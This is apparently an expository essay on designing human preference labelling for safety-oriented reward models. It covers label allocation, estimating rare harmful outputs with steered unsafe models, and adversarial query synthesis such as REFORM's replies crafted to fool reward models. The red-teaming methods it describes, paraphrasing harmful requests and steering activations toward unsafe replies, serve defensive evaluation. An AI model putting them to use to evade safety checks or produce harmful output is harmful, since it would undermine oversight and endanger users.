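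Finding the best of N replies in a knockout tournament takes N − 1 comparisons, so 16 replies need 15. Pukdee and colleagues put the number at about log₂ N, which is the number of rounds, and use it to argue that a larger N suits projects with few labels. With N = 16, finding the best reply for 2,048 prompts would take 30,720 comparisons, far more than the 8,192 needed with N = 2. Their advice holds only if picking the best of a set takes annotators much less effort than comparing its members in pairs.

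### Allocating labels by stakes

A designer can also decide in advance how much accuracy matters for each kind of prompt. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, study how to divide a budget of human labels among many estimates, such as the answers to different survey questions. Let w be the importance of an estimate, A the variance of a single label and c its cost. With n labels, the weighted error is wA/n, and one more label reduces it by about wA/n². The best allocation makes this reduction the same per dollar everywhere, so that

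n ∝ √(wA/c)

Suppose hazardous requests make up 0.1 per cent of use, but an error on one does 1,000 times as much harm as an ordinary error. The importance of the hazardous class is 0.001 × 1,000 = 1, and the importance of all other requests is 0.999. If noise and cost are equal, the hazardous class should get about half of 10,000 labels. Dividing the labels in proportion to use would give that class only 10. If each hazardous label cost four times as much because it needed an expert, the same budget would buy about 1,670 hazardous labels and 3,330 ordinary ones.

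The noise is unlikely to be equal in the two classes, and its effect depends on what the developer wants to estimate. Suppose hazardous pairs typically have a reward gap of 6 and ordinary pairs a gap of 0. Annotators nearly always agree on the hazardous pairs, so a few labels are enough to estimate how often the better reply wins, and the hazardous class's share falls from 50 to 9 per cent. However, near-unanimous labels reveal little about the size of the gap, so if the developer wants to estimate the reward gaps themselves, the share rises from 50 to 91 per cent.

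Apparent agreement can also be misleading. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) uses a similar rule and describes a dataset in which human judgements didn't vary in the five lowest-scoring groups, so moving labels elsewhere was sensible. The method keeps at least two labels in each group. But if one hazardous reply in 100 fools annotators, two labels would almost certainly miss it, and 20 would miss it about four times in five. Ye and colleagues add an allowance for uncertainty to each estimate of the noise, so that a class with few labels isn't neglected because its first answers happened to agree. In their simulations, this method needed up to 22.7 per cent fewer labels than an even allocation to reach the same accuracy. On a real survey the saving was at most 4.5 per cent.

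In Ye and colleagues' framework, the weight represents how sharply the loss from a decision rises as the estimate moves away from the truth, which is again an approximation for small errors. Someone has to set the factor of 1,000 by judging how bad the harm is, because no formula supplies it, and that person need not be an annotator. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026), annotators say whether safety was the reason for a choice, and the designers decide how much more such choices count when they set a more confident label for them. For instance, labels of 0.9 for ordinary choices and 0.99 for safety choices would train the reward model towards reward gaps of 2.2 and 4.6, respectively.

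The data can also introduce weights unnoticed. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) shows that once one group of users supplies a large enough share of the comparisons, the learned reward follows that group's ordering. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) makes the standard more explicit by training a reward model to rank responses by how severely they violate written guidelines. But this ranking doesn't show how many times worse one violation is than another.

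When the weight only determines how labels are divided, a moderately wrong value has little effect because the rule uses the square root of the weight. The table assumes that the true factor is 1,000 and that noise and cost are equal.

| Factor the designer assumes | Hazardous labels out of 10,000 | Weighted error relative to the best allocation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 307 | 8.4 |
| 100 | 2,403 | 1.4 |
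| 1,000 | 5,001 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 7,598 | 1.4 |
| 100,000 | 9,091 | 3.0 |

Being wrong by a factor of ten in either direction raises the weighted error by 37 per cent. Allocating labels in proportion to use, which gives the hazardous class 10 labels, would make the weighted error 250 times as large as it needs to be.

A wrong weight in the reward itself does far more harm. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* warns that a developer who adds a learned safety reward to a task reward must tune the balance carefully, especially when the two have different scales. In the tail example, the policy produced the harmful output 8,100 times too often because the penalty for it was ten times too small, −1 instead of −10.

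## Whether comparisons can reveal rare failures

A reward model may score a harmful output at −1 when the correct score is −10. More comparisons can correct this error only if annotators see outputs of that kind and their answers show how bad those outputs are. Both conditions are hard to meet for a rare failure, meaning a seriously harmful output that the system produces with very low probability. The data may contain no failures. If annotators see failures, they may have to choose the less bad of two. If a failure appears next to an ordinary output, nearly everyone rejects the failure, so their answers give little information about how much worse it is. Different rewards can also fit every answer equally well yet lead to different policies.

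### When the data contain no failures

Suppose one output in 10,000 is a failure. A set of 10,000 random pairs holds 20,000 outputs, so it contains two failures on average and has a 13.5 per cent chance of containing none. A developer needs about 30,000 outputs for a 95 per cent chance of at least one failure. Estimating the failure rate with a standard error of 10 per cent of its value requires about 100 failures, or about a million outputs.

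A safety test that samples one reply per prompt can easily miss rare failures. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five language models 313 harmful requests with no trick wording. When Llama-3.1-8B replied once to each request, choosing the most likely next word at every step, a judge model rated its replies to 1.6 per cent of the requests as harmful. With 10,000 randomly sampled replies per request, 74 per cent of the requests produced at least one harmful reply. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant model, the figure rose from 0.3 to 17.9 per cent.

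Sampling this much is expensive, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They draw replies from a second, unsafe model that produces harmful replies more often, and then correct for the difference. With k replies drawn from the unsafe model q, the estimated probability of harm under the original policy π is

(1/k) · Σ h(y) · π(y|x)/q(y|x)

where h(y) is 1 if the judge finds reply y harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose the true probability is 0.0001 and the unsafe model makes every harmful reply 2,000 times as likely, so that it produces one 20 per cent of the time. Of 500 replies, about 100 are harmful, and each counts as 1/2,000 of a failure. The estimate is 100/2,000/500, or 0.0001, with a standard error of about 9 per cent. Ordinary sampling would need 1.25 million replies to be as precise.

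Real savings are smaller, because the ratio π/q varies between replies and a few large values can dominate the sum. Angell and colleagues build the unsafe model by computing the average difference between the original model's internal activations on safe and unsafe examples, then adding a multiple of that difference to the activations as the model writes. They then make the two models more similar, for instance by having the original model write everything after the first few words. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies.

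The method can reportedly estimate failure probabilities around 0.0001 from 500 replies. But the check on these estimates used 10,000 ordinary replies, which contain only one failure on average at that rate, and it excluded requests for which the ordinary replies contained none. The check is therefore much more convincing for failures that occur once in 100 replies than for those that occur once in 10,000. The method also requires access to the model's weights and a judge that recognises the harm. If the unsafe model's failures are blatant while the original model's are subtle, the estimate will usually be too low.

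The wording of a request also affects how often a model fails. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase each request 25 times without trying to defeat the safeguards. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated chance that the language model Phi-4 would give a harmful reply rose from about one in a million to 19 per cent. A low failure rate for one wording is therefore weak evidence that the rate is low for other wordings.

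In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) approach rare failures in stages, without access to the model's weights. They score replies for severity, keep the prompts that led to the most severe ones, and explore similar prompts for even worse replies. If they keep a tenth at each stage, they can reach an event with a probability of one in 10,000 in four stages, without having to find anything rarer than one in ten at any stage. With as few as 200 queries, they could estimate how often models write extremely long replies. The estimates apply to an artificial distribution of prompts, so they don't show how often users would see the behaviour. The method also requires severity to increase gradually, as reply length does, and dangerous advice may not meet that condition.

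The harmful replies that such searches find are more useful for training a reward model than the estimated rate is. In the example above, 500 replies from the unsafe model supply about 100 failures to compare with ordinary replies, whereas 10,000 random pairs supply two. The developer doesn't have to weight the answers to these comparisons, because under the Bradley–Terry model an answer depends only on the two rewards, not on how often the policy produces either reply.

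### When both outputs are unacceptable

Suppose someone asks how to poison a neighbour and the policy produces two usable sets of instructions. An annotator can pick the less harmful one, but that choice would be equally likely whether the rewards were 5 and 4 or −5 and −6. Comparisons within a prompt don't set a zero point for the reward, so the developer can't use the learned reward to decide when the system should give no answer.

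One remedy is to compare replies with a fixed reference answer, such as a short refusal, whose reward is set to zero. If annotators prefer the refusal to a reply 88 per cent of the time, the reply's reward is −2. But a positive reward means different things for different requests, because a refusal is a good answer to a request for poison and a bad answer to a request for a recipe.

In *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, Rho and Lee (2025) instead let annotators reject every reply. If rejecting them all has a reward of zero, the chance of choosing reply i is exp(r_i) / (1 + Σ exp(r_j)), where the sum is over all the replies shown. The table gives the predicted answers for two pairs, each with a reward gap of 1.

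| Rewards of the two replies | Chooses the better reply | Chooses the worse reply | Rejects both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 2 | 70.5% | 25.9% | 3.5% |
| −2 and −3 | 11.4% | 4.2% | 84.4% |

In an ordinary comparison, annotators would pick the better reply 73 per cent of the time for both pairs, so their choices would not distinguish one pair from the other. Rho and Lee point out that the HelpSteer2-Preference dataset already let annotators mark both replies as invalid, but its developers removed those pairs before training.

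Rho and Lee tested their method on film reviews, using a sentiment classifier to simulate the annotators. When the system chose the best of 32 continuations instead of writing only one, the number of unacceptable continuations that the reward model wrongly accepted rose from 104 to 210. Generating the continuations in two batches of 16, and accepting one only if it scored well above zero, reduced the number to 63. The reward model's zero point gave Rho and Lee a fixed reference for setting this stricter threshold, but it didn't cause the improvement alone, since the model already had a zero point when it accepted the 210.

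An annotator may reject both replies because they are dull, so a developer who cares about harm should ask about harm separately. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had crowdworkers mark a reply as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. The crowdworkers then ranked the replies separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings and safety labels. The cost model treats each label as a comparison with an imaginary reply on the boundary between safe and unsafe, whose cost is zero. Under this model, a reply with cost C has a 1/(1 + exp(−C)) chance of being labeled unsafe.

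After three rounds of training, the share of harmful replies to the evaluation prompts fell from 53.08 to 2.45 per cent. This drop can't be attributed to the labels alone, because each round also added new data and, from the second round, prompts that researchers had written to provoke failures. Crowdworkers agreed with one another more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately (69 and 67 per cent of the time, respectively) than when they gave a single overall preference (62 per cent).

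*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) objects that the cost model must give one of two harmless replies a higher cost, and shows two safe replies that the model scored as unsafe. The rankings don't force that mistake, since any cost below zero counts as safe and the two replies could have costs of −3 and −2. But the examples suggest that the labels don't always keep the costs of harmless replies below zero.

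A more serious problem is that Dai and colleagues limit the average cost, so a model can meet the limit despite rare, severe failures. For example, if 1 per cent of replies have a cost of 50 and the rest have a cost of −1, the average is −0.49, which satisfies a limit of zero. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two later methods that replace this limit. HC-RLHF requires a safety guarantee that holds with high confidence, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs.

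Safety labels fix the zero point of a cost model but not how far above it an unsafe output lies. In one task from Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, a simulated robot had to reach targets without hitting obstacles while keeping its average cost below 20. A policy trained with a cost model like that of Dai and colleagues had a true cost of 26.97. In such tasks one collision often leads to others, so a few runs have extremely high costs, which the cost model underestimated.

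As a remedy, Li and colleagues propose a dead zone, which trains the cost model to score unsafe behaviour above a positive number δ rather than just above zero. When δ started at 1, the true cost fell to 18.50 and the robot did its task almost as well, but a value of 2 made it too cautious. They adjust δ during training until the predicted share of unsafe runs matches the labelled share. The labelled share measures how often the robot is unsafe, not how badly, so the extra severity that δ adds is still mostly an assumption.

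### When everyone gives the same answer

Suppose a parent asks about medicine for a feverish child. One reply gives the correct dose and another gives ten times that dose, and the reward gap between them is 6. Annotators will choose the correct dose 99.75 per cent of the time. After n direct comparisons, the variance of the estimated gap is about 405/n, so measuring the size of the gap takes very many comparisons.

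Intermediate outputs help because annotators disagree about them more often. The developer could add a reply that gives the correct dose but omits a warning, and another that recommends a dose somewhat too high. If each of the four replies is 2 units from the next and each of the three steps gets n/3 comparisons, the variances of the steps add up to 86/n. The table compares chains with equal steps.

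| Intermediate outputs | Size of each step | Variance of the gap | Standard error with 900 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 405/n | 0.67 |
| 1 | 3 | 89/n | 0.31 |
| 2 | 2 | 86/n | 0.31 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 107/n | 0.35 |

One well-placed intermediate output is almost as good as two, and a third makes the estimate slightly worse. The position matters more than the number. An intermediate output that is 1 unit from one end and 5 from the other gives a variance of 311/n if each step gets half of the comparisons. More steps help when the gap is wider. With a gap of 10, direct comparison gives a variance of about 22,000/n, and three evenly spaced intermediate outputs reduce it to 228/n.

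Intermediate outputs also make an infinite estimate less likely. With 99 direct comparisons, there is a 78 per cent chance that all the answers agree. If the developer spreads the 99 comparisons over three steps of 2, the chance that any step gets unanimous answers is under 5 per cent.

This works only if annotators use one standard throughout the chain. If they judge the first step by helpfulness and the last by danger, the sum of the steps mixes the two. Adding steps can also exaggerate the gap if people judge similar outputs more decisively than the Bradley–Terry model predicts, as Bakshi and colleagues found for versions of the same language model.

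A larger difficulty is that the reward gap measures how reliably people choose one output over another, not how much harm the worse one does. Almost everyone would prefer a polite email to either an insulting one or instructions for a bomb, though the bomb instructions could do far more harm. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* proves that if all users share a large enough penalty for unsafe behaviour, a reward model trained on unlimited comparisons ranks every safe course of action above every unsafe one. For single outputs whose other merits range from −1 to 1, any penalty above 2 is large enough, so penalties of 3 and 3,000 fit the same ranking.

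### When different rewards fit the same answers

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) gives a general way to decide when such ambiguity matters. An invariance of a data source is a change to the reward that does not change the data, even with unlimited data. If such changes exist, the reward is only partially identifiable from that source. This ambiguity is harmless for a given use if every reward that fits the data leads to the same result.

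Comparisons can't determine a zero point because adding the same constant to every reward leaves them unchanged. That shift doesn't affect policy training, but it can change what a filter with a fixed cutoff lets through. If annotators never make mistakes, doubling every reward also leaves the comparisons unchanged, but it does affect policy training with the usual penalty.

Skalse and colleagues conclude that noisy answers can be more informative than perfect ones. If mistakes follow the Bradley–Terry model, their frequency reveals the size of the gap in value between two options, whereas perfect answers reveal only which option is preferred. This result requires unlimited data and exactly the right model of mistakes, and neither is realistic for a gap that produces one mistake in 400 answers.

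Knowing only how annotators rank outcomes can be dangerous when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose an AI agent can do a job slowly, for a reward of 0, or take a shortcut that earns 1 but has a 1 per cent chance of destroying a customer's data instead. Every annotator prefers a fast success to a slow one, and a slow success to lost data. These answers fit a reward of −10 for losing the data, in which case the shortcut's average reward is 0.89 and the agent should take it. They also fit a reward of −1,000, in which case the average is −9.01 and the agent should not.

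The developer can resolve this by asking about risks instead of certain outcomes. Skalse and colleagues show that preferences between lotteries (outcomes with stated probabilities) determine the relative sizes of rewards without relying on annotators' mistakes. If an annotator is indifferent between a slow success and a shortcut that loses the data once in 1,000 attempts, losing the data must have a reward of −999. But people weigh very small probabilities poorly, so their answers are probably better for distinguishing −10 from −1,000 than −900 from −1,000.

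Some ambiguity about the reward function is harmless in training but becomes harmful when conditions change. Suppose an action ends well half the time, with a reward of 2, and causes a chemical spill half the time, with a reward of −2. A reward function that swaps the two values gives the action the same average, zero. An expert chooses actions by their averages, so the expert's demonstrations would be the same under either reward function. If spills become 90 per cent likely after deployment, the true average is −1.6 and the swapped one is +1.6. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the data depend only on average values, the learned value of an action can be wrong by any amount wherever conditions change.

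Comparisons avoid this problem if annotators judge what happened, because they can see the spill. But annotators may instead judge whether the agent made a sensible decision. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes two short clips of a car. In the first, the car speeds towards a wall but hasn't yet hit it. In the second, it avoids a crash but gets scraped. The first clip has the higher total reward, although most people would probably prefer the second.

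Knox and colleagues model preferences by regret, the amount by which the actions in a clip fall short of the best available ones. In their experiment, regret predicted people's choices better than summed rewards did. They also prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret identify a reward with the correct optimal policies, while comparisons based on summed rewards can fail to, for example when annotators make no mistakes. But when outcomes are random, regret depends only on average values, so it has the same problem as in the spill example. If an annotator judges only the quality of decisions, the comparisons may not determine the reward for the spill.

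Skalse and colleagues prove that using two sources of data leaves less ambiguity than using either alone if each source settles something that the other leaves open. Comparisons and safety labels meet this condition, because comparisons don't fix the zero point and safety labels don't rank two safe outputs.

### How adaptive selection can preserve a blind spot

Suppose a developer follows Shen and colleagues' procedure and chooses 500 pairs per round from a pool of 22,500. One pair in 1,000 contains a kind of harmful reply that the reward model wrongly scores 6 units above the alternative. Random choice would include one such pair every two rounds on average. Choosing the pairs with the largest p(1−p) would include none, as long as at least 500 other pairs have smaller predicted gaps. Policy training then makes these harmful replies more common in the pool, but the selection rule still doesn't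 choose them.

*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2016) calls such confident errors unknown unknowns, and argues that standard active learning can't discover them because it queries examples on which the model has low confidence. For example, an image classifier trained only on black dogs and pale cats may confidently label every white dog a cat. The paper instead proposes an algorithm that uses each answer to estimate where confident errors are likely, and directs more queries there.

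*Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence* (2018) says blind spots can arise because the training data is unrepresentative, conditions change after training, or the model is unable to express the distinction. These causes also apply to reward models. Liu (2025), in *Circuit-Aware Reward Training*, suggests that reward models are overconfident about rare cases because they get little training on them, but offers no experiments.

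Accurate uncertainty estimates don't necessarily make rare failures easier to find. *Active Learning for Molecular Discovery* (2026) tested selection rules on a search for molecules in space, where the targets were also rare. Choosing the most uncertain candidates worked badly because the model was generally fairly certain about the 29 molecules that astronomers later detected. The paper attributes this to the objective rather than the uncertainty estimate, since the most uncertain candidates are the best for improving the model, but the aim was to find the targets.

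To expose confident errors, every pair needs a minimum chance of selection that doesn't depend on the reward model. Randomness isn't enough if the odds still depend on uncertainty. *On weighted uncertainty sampling in active learning* (2019) finds that drawing examples at random, with better odds for uncertain ones, loses little accuracy and can help when the first labelled examples were badly chosen. But if the odds are proportional to p(1−p), a pair with a predicted reward gap of 6 is about 100 times less likely to be drawn than an even match.

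A blind spot caused by missing features needs a different remedy. If the reward model represents the correct dose and the tenfold dose with the same features, it predicts that annotators will split evenly between them. If ten annotators all choose the correct dose, that prediction is almost certainly wrong, since an even split would produce ten matching answers only 0.2 per cent of the time. Repeating a few queries can therefore reveal that the features need to change.

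### Random audits

The simplest safeguard is to choose some of the pairs at random, which loses little information. For example, if selected pairs are twice as informative as random ones, choosing a tenth of the pairs at random reduces the total information by 5 per cent.

Random audits are good at finding confident errors that are fairly common, but weak at finding rarer failures. If 1 per cent of pairs contain a confident error, an audit of 500 pairs has a 99 per cent chance of including at least one. But if annotators inspect 2,000 random outputs and find no failures, the developer can be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below 0.15 per cent.

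Even if an audit includes a failure, the developer must distinguish it from the annotators' ordinary mistakes. Suppose 10 of 10,000 audited pairs contain a reply that the reward model has confidently overrated, and annotators choose wrongly 5 per cent of the time. About 510 answers will contradict the reward model, but only nine or ten will be due to overrated replies. If the developer shows each of these pairs to two more annotators and keeps those on which both contradict the model again, about nine overrated replies and one mistake remain. This takes about 1,000 extra answers and works only if annotators err independently.

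Developers can also audit the policy directly. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a method that generates the new model's replies to a uniform sample of real user traffic. For GPT-5.4, this predicted the rate of misbehaviour better than deliberately challenging prompts did in six of nine categories of disallowed content. But on average it did no better than assuming the previous model's rates would continue. Eshra and colleagues also note that, like any random sample, the method loses precision when failures are rare enough.

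### Quotas by type of harm

A quota guarantees a minimum number of comparisons for each type of harm. With the 14 categories of Dai and colleagues, a quota of 100 each would take up 1,400 of 10,000 comparisons. If the reward model is confidently wrong about one harmful reply in 50 within a category, 100 comparisons have an 87 per cent chance of including at least one such reply. A random audit would almost never include this many comparisons from a rare category.

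The comparisons within a quota should be chosen at random or include intermediate outputs. If the developer fills the quota with the pairs the reward model is least certain about, the blind spot can persist within that category.

A quota of rare failures is hard to fill. At a failure rate of one in 10,000, collecting 100 failures takes about a million ordinary outputs and a classifier to identify the failures, and the classifier may have the same blind spots as the reward model. An unsafe model like that of Angell and colleagues can supply failures faster, and so can people. *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data* (2024) describes earlier projects in which people searched for a model's confident errors, in one case as a game.

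Quotas also need regular revision. Dai and colleagues changed the mix of prompts each round because their model soon handled most of the original safety prompts well. When they first added prompts written to provoke failures, the cost model's accuracy at telling safe replies from unsafe ones fell from 96 to 85 per cent. They probably tested each cost model on its own round's data. If so, accuracy was high at first partly because the early prompts were easy.

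Developers should set quotas by the type of prompt or output, not by the annotators' answers. Rho and Lee warn that adding copies of cases in which annotators rejected every reply moves the zero point. Suppose annotators reject both replies in 10 per cent of cases and choose each reply in 45 per cent. If the developer copies the rejections until they make up 30 per cent of the data, every learned reward falls by about 1.35, so a reply with a true reward of 1 counts as unacceptable.

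A quota protects only against types of harm that someone has thought to list. An unlisted type gets comparisons only through the random audit, which will probably miss it if it is rare. If the audit does find an unexpected failure, designers can at least record it and add its type to the list.

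## Generating queries about unsafe behaviour

A quota for a rare type of harm can stay unfilled for a long time if the developer waits for the system to fail. With query synthesis, the developer instead constructs a hypothetical failure, such as a crash or a reply that gives dangerous advice, and asks annotators about it before deployment.

### ReQueST and its four searches

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, introduced the method that set the pattern, ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimisation). They first train a generative model on recordings of random actions. It learns what starting situations look like and how each action changes them, so it can imagine trajectories (sequences of situations and actions) that no agent has carried out. A search then adjusts an imagined trajectory τ to maximise

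J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

where J scores how useful a label would be, p is the probability of the starting situation and of each change that follows, and λ sets the strength of the realism penalty. The annotator labels each step good, neutral or unsafe. The researchers retrain the reward model on all the labels so far and repeat the cycle.

Each cycle runs four searches with different versions of J. The table shows what they found in two of the tests.

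| What the search looks for | Navigation task | Racing game |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among four reward models | The edges of the goal and of a trap | The car slowing down at the edge of the road |
| High predicted reward | At first, empty space beyond the goal; later, the goal | The car following the road round a bend |
| Low predicted reward | The trap | The car leaving the road as fast as possible |
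| Novelty, meaning distance from labelled examples | The corners of the map | The car standing still |

Searching for behaviour with high predicted reward is the most direct way to correct errors that the reward model is confident about, which selecting queries by uncertainty misses. In the navigation task, the first examples showed neutral places at the lower left and good places further up and to the right, inside the goal. The reward model wrongly extrapolated that places beyond the goal were also good. The first high-reward queries showed places beyond the goal, and the "neutral" labels they received corrected the error.

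The search for low predicted reward shows annotators behaviour that the model already scores low, so it can't expose a danger that the model scores highly. It helps by supplying unsafe examples, which are scarce in ordinary driving. In the racing game, leaving it out hurt results the most. In a third test, on handwritten digits, searching for novelty helped at first but later wasted queries, because images that were far apart according to the formula often showed the same digit.

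### What the navigation result shows

In the navigation task, the agent began training in the lower left corner of a map, far from the trap. In the test, it started in the upper right corner, close to the trap. Two baselines collected labels only for trajectories an agent had carried out in training, which hardly ever reached the trap. Their reward models detected none of the unsafe states, and their agents failed 75 per cent of the time. ReQueST's reward model detected every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap.

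Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the test to favour synthesis. They wrote the rules of movement by hand instead of learning them, and they set λ to zero, so a query could place the agent anywhere on the map. Labelling random positions also taught the reward model about the trap, but more slowly. Much of ReQueST's advantage therefore came from being able to ask about any position. When the agent started from the same corner in training and testing, ReQueST did no better than the baselines.

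A program that knew the true rewards answered the queries in place of human annotators, so the experiments included no misread queries. It gave category labels rather than comparisons, although Reddy and colleagues note that comparisons could replace them. The labels identified unsafe places, but the researchers chose how heavily to penalise them, setting the reward in the navigation task at 1 for good, 0 for neutral and −10 for unsafe. A place that the reward model considers 90 per cent likely to be good and 10 per cent likely to be unsafe therefore has an expected reward of −0.1.

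### Real annotators and a three-dimensional world

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tested ReQueST with paid contractors. The agent had to collect apples in a simulated arena, seen in the first person, without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena by keyboard, and the generative model learned from their recordings. Contractors spent another ten hours rating the imagined videos by drawing a curve for each one of how well the agent was doing over time. The first 500 videos showed random actions, and 200 more came from searches for videos with high or low predicted reward.

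The resulting agent collected two of the three apples on average. A conventional agent collected all three, but only after falling at least 900 times in training. Depending on the size of the arena, ReQueST reduced unsafe incidents in training by a factor of 3 to 20. The remaining training incidents were all falls by contractors as they explored. When the researchers removed those recordings and repeated the whole process, the agent was about as safe as before.

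That was possible because the contractors gave the lowest score as soon as the agent came close to the edge, so the reward model didn't need examples of falls. Rahtz and colleagues point out that some dangers have no such lead-up, as when a robot holds a porcelain cup above a stone floor. A medical reply with one wrong digit in the dose is similar.

They also tried the original three category labels, but the agent barely managed to eat one apple. Only about ten of the 500 random videos showed an apple being eaten, so the reward model had little to learn from. Randomly imagined videos miss rare events for the same reason that random samples do.

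### Imagining scenes that separate rival rewards

*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) applies query synthesis to comparisons. Its program draws several sets of reward weights that fit the answers so far, works out the best route for a robot under each set, and shows the annotator the two routes whose comparison has the highest information gain. It also redesigns the scene. Suppose one set of weights penalises crossing asphalt and another doesn't. The shortest route is best under both sets if it has no asphalt. When the program changes that route to asphalt, the two sets give different best routes, and the annotator's answer shows which set is closer to the truth.

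In a study with 25 people, each participant answered six queries per task for each method. To measure accuracy, the researchers told participants which behaviour to prefer. With the designed queries, the median correlation between the learned and intended rewards was 0.97 for carrying a cup across a table and 0.78 for street navigation. Random routes in random scenes gave 0.75 and 0.57, though the difference on the table task wasn't statistically significant. Participants also found the designed queries easier, giving them a median rating of 6 out of 7, against 4.5 for the random ones. Random routes in random scenes had been competitive on navigation with simulated users, which suggests that simulations can fail to reflect how confusing queries affect people.

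### Using a reward model to find its own errors

*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) applies a similar idea to language models with a method called REFORM. A language model writes a new reply, and the reward model's scores guide its choice of words towards a reply that the reward model scores wrongly. To find underrated replies, REFORM uses a language model trained on ordinary preferences, which should write good answers, and favours words that lower the score. It finds overrated replies with a model trained on reversed preferences, which should write bad answers, by favouring words that raise the score. A fluency term is meant to keep the text readable.

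REFORM starts from the 5 per cent of training pairs that the reward model orders correctly with the most confidence, which selection by p(1−p) would skip. It keeps a new reply only if the reward model ranks it incorrectly against the other reply in the original pair. It then adds the new pairs to the data, with the intended labels, and retrains the reward model from scratch.

They tested this on Anthropic HH and BeaverTails, two datasets that cover harmful requests, using reward models built on Mistral 7B. Both datasets grew by exactly a tenth, which equals two new replies for every selected pair. Either every new reply fooled the reward model, or the published counts include replies that the filter should have removed.

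The retrained models performed better on average when another language model added padding, repetition or misspellings to the test replies, but slightly worse with capital letters. Accuracy on unaltered pairs fell from 63.28 to 62.69 per cent on Anthropic HH and from 68.75 to 67.01 per cent on BeaverTails. These drops equal three and nine pairs out of 512, respectively. Training the existing BeaverTails model further on the new pairs alone reduced its accuracy to 51.51 per cent, barely better than chance, so generated failures need to be mixed with ordinary data.

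Harmful replies that the reward model overrates matter most for safety, and REFORM found these only about as well as simpler methods, such as asking a language model to rewrite a reply. It was clearly better at finding good replies that the reward model underrated. In one published example, both replies in the original pair helped with a cyberattack, and the reward model scored both above a clumsily written refusal.

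No person judged the new replies before training. Each was labelled according to which model wrote it, so the label is wrong if the model trained on reversed preferences writes something harmless. Pathmanathan and Huang suggest sending such replies to annotators, which would turn them into ordinary comparison queries.

Correcting errors in this way can also improve the final policy. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports that policies trained with hardened reward models stayed closer to the reference model and did better with a language-model judge. Hardening the reward model more strongly did not significantly improve the judge's preferences further, and it made the reward model fit ordinary data worse.

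### Pairs that people can answer reliably

Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, construct both halves of a pair at once. They represent outputs and the annotator's ideal output as points in a space, and assume that the annotator prefers whichever output is closer to the ideal. If D_A and D_B are the squared distances of A and B from the ideal, the chance of choosing A is the logistic function of

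(D_B − D_A) / (σ√(D_A² + D_B²))

where σ sets the amount of noise. The denominator grows as the outputs move away from the ideal, so answers become unreliable when two outputs are very far apart as well as when they are nearly identical.

Suppose the ideal is at 1 on a line, the current estimate is at 0, and σ is 0.5. The designer places one output at r and the other at −r. The annotator chooses the closer output 63 per cent of the time when r is 0.1, 88 per cent when r is 1, and 63 per cent when r is 10. With constant noise, moving the outputs further apart would always make the answer more certain.

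Nadagouda and colleagues derive from this model that the pair should be centred on the current estimate, aligned with the direction of greatest uncertainty, and spaced a moderate distance apart. Calculating such a pair directly is much faster than scoring every pair in a large pool.

The method has had little testing on language. It beat random pairs in simulations, but in a test on summaries of Reddit posts, the researchers could only choose existing pairs close to the calculated optimum, so they didn't test turning a calculated point into new text. They also assume that people struggle to compare distant outputs, such as a poem and a recipe. This assumption suits matters of taste better than safety, because people can easily choose between a correct dose and a fatal one.

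### Matched pairs

A generated failure still has to be paired with another reply, and a poorly chosen pair can lead the reward model to penalise the wrong feature. Suppose that danger lowers a reply's reward by 6 and bluntness has no effect, but every harmful reply in the data is blunt and every safe one contains caveats. The comparisons then determine only the sum of the two effects, so weights of −1 for danger and −5 for bluntness fit the answers as well as the true weights of −6 and 0. With the wrong weights, a harmful reply that contains caveats scores 5 units too high. At β = 1, this makes the predicted odds that it is preferred to a safe reply with caveats about 150 times too high.

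The remedy is a matched pair, in which an acceptable output differs from the harmful one in the harmful feature and little else. If both replies contain caveats, bluntness doesn't affect the choice, and the answer reflects only which reply is more dangerous. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes a safety classifier, pairs harmful examples with harmless ones that have the same topic and vocabulary but a different intent, so that the classifier can't rely on keywords. *PRIMT* (2025) does something similar for robots by changing as few steps as possible in a good trajectory to make it worse than the original.

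It is usually easier to make a pair of safe and unsafe outputs by starting with the harmful one and repairing it. *SafetyPairs* (Helbling, Palaskar et al., 2025) found that this gave more realistic images than making safe ones unsafe, since most unsafe images have only one thing wrong with them. Even so, 72 per cent of the edits failed an automatic check and people rejected 23 per cent of the rest, leaving about 22 of every 100.

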